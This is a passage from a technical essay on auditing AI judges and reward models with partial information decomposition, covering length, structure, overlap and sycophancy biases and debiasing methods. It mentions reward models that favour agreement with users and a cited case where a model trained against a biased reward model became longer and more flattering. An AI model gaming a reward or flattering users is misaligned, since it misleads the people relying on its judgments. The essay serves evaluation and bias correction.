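*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* also lists uses of PID less closely related to AI judges. These include interpreting diffusion models, which generate images from text, and knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and the training objective includes redundant information. Halder and colleagues have used PID to study spurious associations in datasets.

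Fairness analysis is the closest of these uses to an audit. It may test whether a decision carries information about a protected characteristic, such as sex, beyond what legitimate criteria already reveal. PID can be used for this by making the protected characteristic the target and the decision one of the sources. For an AI judge, the target might be the writer's native language, and the sources the judge's score and the quality of the writing. Unique information in the score about native language would then suggest a bias that quality does not explain. The usual decomposition has the score as its target, so its parts are not comparable with the parts of this one.

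### Would another definition have changed the results?

The table summarises the four studies covered in detail.

| Study | Sources | Definition | Estimator | Choices varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and question | BROJA | BATCH | Pooling, threshold |
| Fang and colleagues | Video and sound, given an instruction | BROJA | BATCH | Pooling, threshold |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden states at image and question positions | Smaller of the two informations | Normalising flows and Gaussian formulas | Pooling, number of dimensions |
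| SLIDER | Earlier steps and current step | BROJA | CVX | Number of clusters |

The robustness tests in these studies change how the decomposition is estimated but keep the same definition of it. The choice of definition hardly matters for the image benchmarks with up to four options. In Fang and colleagues' figures, the image alone carries at most about 0.03 bits on these benchmarks, so no part of the decomposition can differ by more than that between any two of the 14 monotonic measures. On POPE, the image alone carries up to 0.43 bits, so the choice of definition could matter a good deal.

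The choice of redundancy definition matters most for the questions about sight and sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, BROJA gives 1.42 video-unique bits and 0.32 bits of synergy. If redundancy were instead defined as the smaller of the amounts of information that video and sound each provide alone, the same estimates would give 0.65 bits of redundancy, 0.77 video-unique bits, no sound-unique information and 0.97 bits of synergy. Synergy would then be the largest part, and the results would no longer suggest that the model barely combines its inputs. That definition has serious flaws of its own, as Grader B showed. But the finding of low synergy depends on BROJA as well as on the model, unlike the drop in accuracy without sound, which does not depend on any definition of redundancy.

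## What the parts say about a judge's quality

The decomposition describes what a verdict depends on, but that isn't enough to determine the judge's quality. If the response pair alone supplies most of the information, the judge could have reached the same verdicts without reading the request, but this doesn't prove that it is biased. If most of the information is synergy, this doesn't prove that the judge understands the request. One example demonstrates both points.

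Suppose users ask factual questions and suggest an answer to each. The judge compares a right response with a wrong one, shown in random order, and users suggest the right and wrong answers equally often. A sycophantic judge picks whichever answer the user suggested, so it has 1 bit of synergy and no response-unique information. A truthful judge picks the right answer whatever the user suggested, so it has 1 bit of response-unique information and no synergy, which looks like bias even though this is the better judge.

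### When ignoring the prompt is right

Inferring bias from the response-unique part depends on three premises: a response is good only in relation to a request, a preference that stays the same whatever the request therefore can't be about quality, and the response-unique part measures only such preferences.

The first premise is too strong. A response that contradicts itself or breaks off mid-sentence is worse under nearly any prompt. Suppose half of the pairs in an audit contain one such response, and in the other half the prompt determines which response is better, with each equally likely. A faultless judge then has 0.5 bits of response-unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. To reduce the response-unique part to zero, it would have to pick the incoherent response half the time.

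The last premise is false because the parts also depend on the mix of prompts. When 90% of prompts ask for long answers, a judge that follows every prompt still has 0.531 bits of response-unique information.

Length is a harder case than coherence, because extra words can be padding or substance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, and a finding that an uncorrected reward model's scores stop rising much with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. That would make sense if the model rewarded extra words for the information they add, though a crude preference for length could level off too.

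### Synergy without understanding

Synergy doesn't measure the direction of the prompt's effect, so a judge that does the opposite of every instruction has the same synergy as one that follows them all.

A judge can also get the right answers for a shallow reason. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested reward models for overlap bias, a tendency to reward words that the prompt and response share. They measured overlap as

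(tokens that occur in both the prompt and the response) / (tokens in the response).

A judge that picks whichever response shares more words with the prompt will get every verdict right when it compares an essay on Napoleon with one on Nelson and half of the prompts ask for each. It then has 1 bit of synergy. If half of the prompts instead ask for an account of the war that discusses Napoleon, and the other half ask for one that doesn't mention Napoleon, both prompts contain the name and the judge picks the Napoleon essay every time. Half of its verdicts are now wrong, and it has 1 response-unique bit and no synergy. An auditor can expose a word-matching judge with edits like these, which reverse the correct verdict without changing the words the prompt shares with each response.

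Real reward models show less of this bias than the example might suggest. FsfairX, one of the models that Shinoda and colleagues tested, was right on 79.5% of pairs in which the preferred response had the higher overlap and 82.5% of pairs in which it had the lower. A model that rewarded overlap should do better on the first group. But the overlap measure divides by response length, so a preference for long responses could hide a preference for shared words. When Shinoda and colleagues added a length penalty, the figures became 86.7% and 86.0%, which fits that explanation but is still little sign of overlap bias.

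Agreement with the user is better documented. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it only on questions where the reward model ranked the right answer first when the user suggested nothing. A linear correction to the model's activations could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other trade-offs. The decomposition doesn't separate the two kinds of agreement either, because it counts any change in the verdict that a suggestion causes as synergy, whether or not the suggestion was correct.

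### Biases that researchers have measured

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both. They tested four reward models and three language models as judges. Three people also judged each pair.

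For each feature, the study reports skew, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the judge disagrees with the human majority.

Judges preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. If the order is random, knowing which response is structured provides 0.515 bits about the verdict, while knowing which is wordier provides 0.030. Reward models agreed with people most on structure, with miscalibration of about 15%, even though equating response-only influence with bias would make structure a much worse fault than wordiness. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, so choosing at random would have matched the human majority more often.

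The training data may explain part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 examples from the preference data behind all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that the models seem to have amplified. Across the five features, the average correlation between feature and verdict on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

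Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing response had the exaggerated feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had preferred structure about as often as people did, and flattery less often. In these two cases, penalising a preference because it concerned a response feature made the judges worse.

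Shinoda and colleagues try to correct several biases without retraining. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, number of paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks or bold text. They then hold these neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores a response. The table compares this method with two older length corrections, using FsfairX's percentage accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark.

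| Correction | Stylish response is better | Stylish response is worse | Overall, including a middle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| Fixing neurons | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

Subtracting the effect of length raised accuracy by 30 points where style was misleading, lowered it by 29 where style was a good guide, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Fixing neurons avoided this trade-off but did very little for this model. It helped more when reward models labelled the data used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising that model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX and from 37.5% to 41.9% with a smaller reward model.

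*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward head, the layer that outputs the reward. It learns a direction in the model's internal representation of a text for each attribute on a fixed list, such as length, confidence or flattery, and reduces the head's weight along the directions of the attributes it selects. For a new dataset, it selects attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a benchmark of judge biases.

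The selection step uses no labels, so it treats a strong dependence on an attribute as a reason to reduce that dependence. Two safeguards limit the harm from this: people chose the list of attributes in advance, and each edit is sized so that accuracy on a labelled validation set falls by no more than a fixed amount. The training results are more persuasive than the benchmark results, because the benchmarks concentrate on cases where style misleads and so favour any method that weakens its influence. Training a Llama model on the edited rewards instead of the original ones lowered its verbosity score from 0.70 to 0.55 and its sycophancy score from 0.11 to 0.03, while its rated quality barely changed (4.01 against 4.02 out of 10).

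Biases may also be hard to remove one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery gave responses that were both longer and more flattering.

### Comparing the judge with people or verified answers

An auditor can learn more from the parts by also decomposing a second set of verdicts on the same prompts and response pairs, either from people or, for tasks such as programming, from automatic tests. Comparing the two sets accounts for skewed prompts, since a high response-unique part is no cause for concern if correct verdicts have the same one. It also shows how much credit for coherence is normal. If a judge's verdicts have 0.8 bits of response-unique information and people's verdicts have 0.3 on the same data, the auditor needs to explain the extra 0.5 bits.

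There is some evidence that human preferences draw on both kinds of information. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four features to models that predict human choices. Three describe the response alone (its length, its toxicity and whether it is a refusal), and one measures its similarity to the prompt. The best model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking), whereas no model had reached 0.74 from text alone. Individual features had weak effects, and their interactions mattered more. This is plausible for refusals, because they are right for some requests and wrong for others.

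Two sets of verdicts can have equal parts and still differ, though. Suppose the correct choice is always the response with the requested length, and half of the prompts ask for long answers. Some prompts also ask for formal or informal language, independently of length.

| Judge | Response-unique bits | Synergy bits | Agreement with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the requested length | 0 | 1 | 100% |
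| Reverses the requested length | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Follows the requested formality | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Follows length half the time, the prompt otherwise | 0.189 | 0.311 | 75% |
| Always picks the longer response | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first three judges have the same parts as the correct verdicts, but only one of them is accurate. The judge in the fourth row has quite different parts and is right more often than two of those three. The auditor should therefore report each judge's agreement with the correct verdicts next to its parts.

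Decomposing the judge's errors can also help, with the target recording whether each verdict was correct. The judge that always picks the longer response is wrong exactly when the prompt asks for a short answer, so its errors carry 1 prompt-unique bit, which shows the auditor where to look. This decomposition reveals nothing about the judge that reverses every request, because that judge is always wrong and the target never varies.

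The comparison needs more human judgments than an ordinary audit, because people have to judge each pair under several prompts. Small panels also inflate the synergy estimate, just as too few repeated verdicts inflate it for an AI judge. If people are evenly split on every item, the inputs carry no information about the verdict, but with three raters per item they appear to supply 0.31 bits.

People are an imperfect standard, too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a single statistic of labellers' bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement with the user. If labellers favour agreement, a reward model can match their parts and their verdicts and still be sycophantic. Similarly, people and judges both prefer lists, which suggests the judges learned human taste correctly but doesn't establish that lists make better answers. Where automatic tests or proofs exist,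 I would use those instead of human judgments.

### Taking the suspected feature as a source

The other way to connect the parts with quality is to change the sources. The auditor uses a suspected feature, such as which response is longer, as one source and the content that ought to decide the verdict as the other, instead of using the prompt and the responses.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for image datasets in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*. Their measure of spuriousness is Unq(B), the information about the correct label L that is unique to the suspected features B under BROJA when the core features F are the other source. Adding features to B can't lower Unq(B), and adding features to F can't raise it.

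They tested the measure on bird photographs, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and on two sets of artificial images with a digit above a car or truck. The suspected features were the background in the photographs and the digit in the artificial images. For each dataset, they grouped the images into clusters, computed the parts, and trained a classifier. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and suspected feature, such as waterbirds on land. Balancing a dataset means giving every combination the same number of images.

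| Dataset | Unq(B) in bits, original | Unq(B) in bits, balanced | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.167 | 0.0001 | 29.75% | 86.60% |
| Digits and vehicles 1.0 | 0.173 | 0.0002 | 90.73% | 91.42% |
| Digits and vehicles 2.0 | 0.562 | 0.246 | 79.79% | 86.94% |

Less spuriousness goes with better worst-group accuracy within each dataset, but not between datasets. The original bird set and the first vehicle set, for example, have almost the same spuriousness, but their accuracies differ by 61 points.

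The amounts are also doubtful because Unq(B) should be zero, however skewed the dataset is. A bird's appearance determines whether it is a waterbird, so the background adds nothing for someone who sees the bird clearly. The positive values must come from clusters that lose most of the information in the bird's appearance. A classifier that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group extracts at least 0.43 bits about a balanced label, but the four parts for the balanced birds add up to only 0.035 bits. The measure may still indicate which feature is easier to learn, which helps predict what a classifier will do.

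Halder and colleagues acknowledge that someone must first identify the core and suspected features, and that small changes in the data can greatly affect the parts. A later paper, *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025), uses counterexamples to compare several candidate measures and proposes a new one, which agreed with measures such as worst-group accuracy on six datasets.

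An audit must use the judge's verdict as the target instead of the correct label. Let B be the position of the longer response and F the position of the better one, and suppose the better response is longer in 80% of pairs. The table shows BROJA's parts for three judges, in bits. The last judge is a reward model that gives 3 points to the better response and 3 to the longer one.

| Judge | Unq(B) | Redundancy | Unq(F) | Synergy | I(B;V given F) |
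|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response | 0 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the longer response | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Weights both equally | 0 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

The spuriousness measure separates the first two judges, which agree on 80% of the pairs. But it is also zero for the reward model that gives length as much weight as quality. Under BROJA, a suspected feature has unique information only if it is more useful than the core content for at least one decision. A judge can therefore have a considerable length bias even when Unq(B) is zero.

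The last column, the sum of Unq(B) and the synergy, detects that bias. It is zero exactly when the verdict does not depend on length among pairs with the same F. I would report this sum first, then use the separate parts to describe the bias.

A usable F is hard to find. If F is the full text, it includes the length, so B adds nothing and every judge passes. If F is a set of human quality ratings, it reflects the raters' taste for length. Rewriting a response to change one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, avoids this choice to the extent that the rewrite leaves the content unchanged. Only that feature can then explain a consistent preference.
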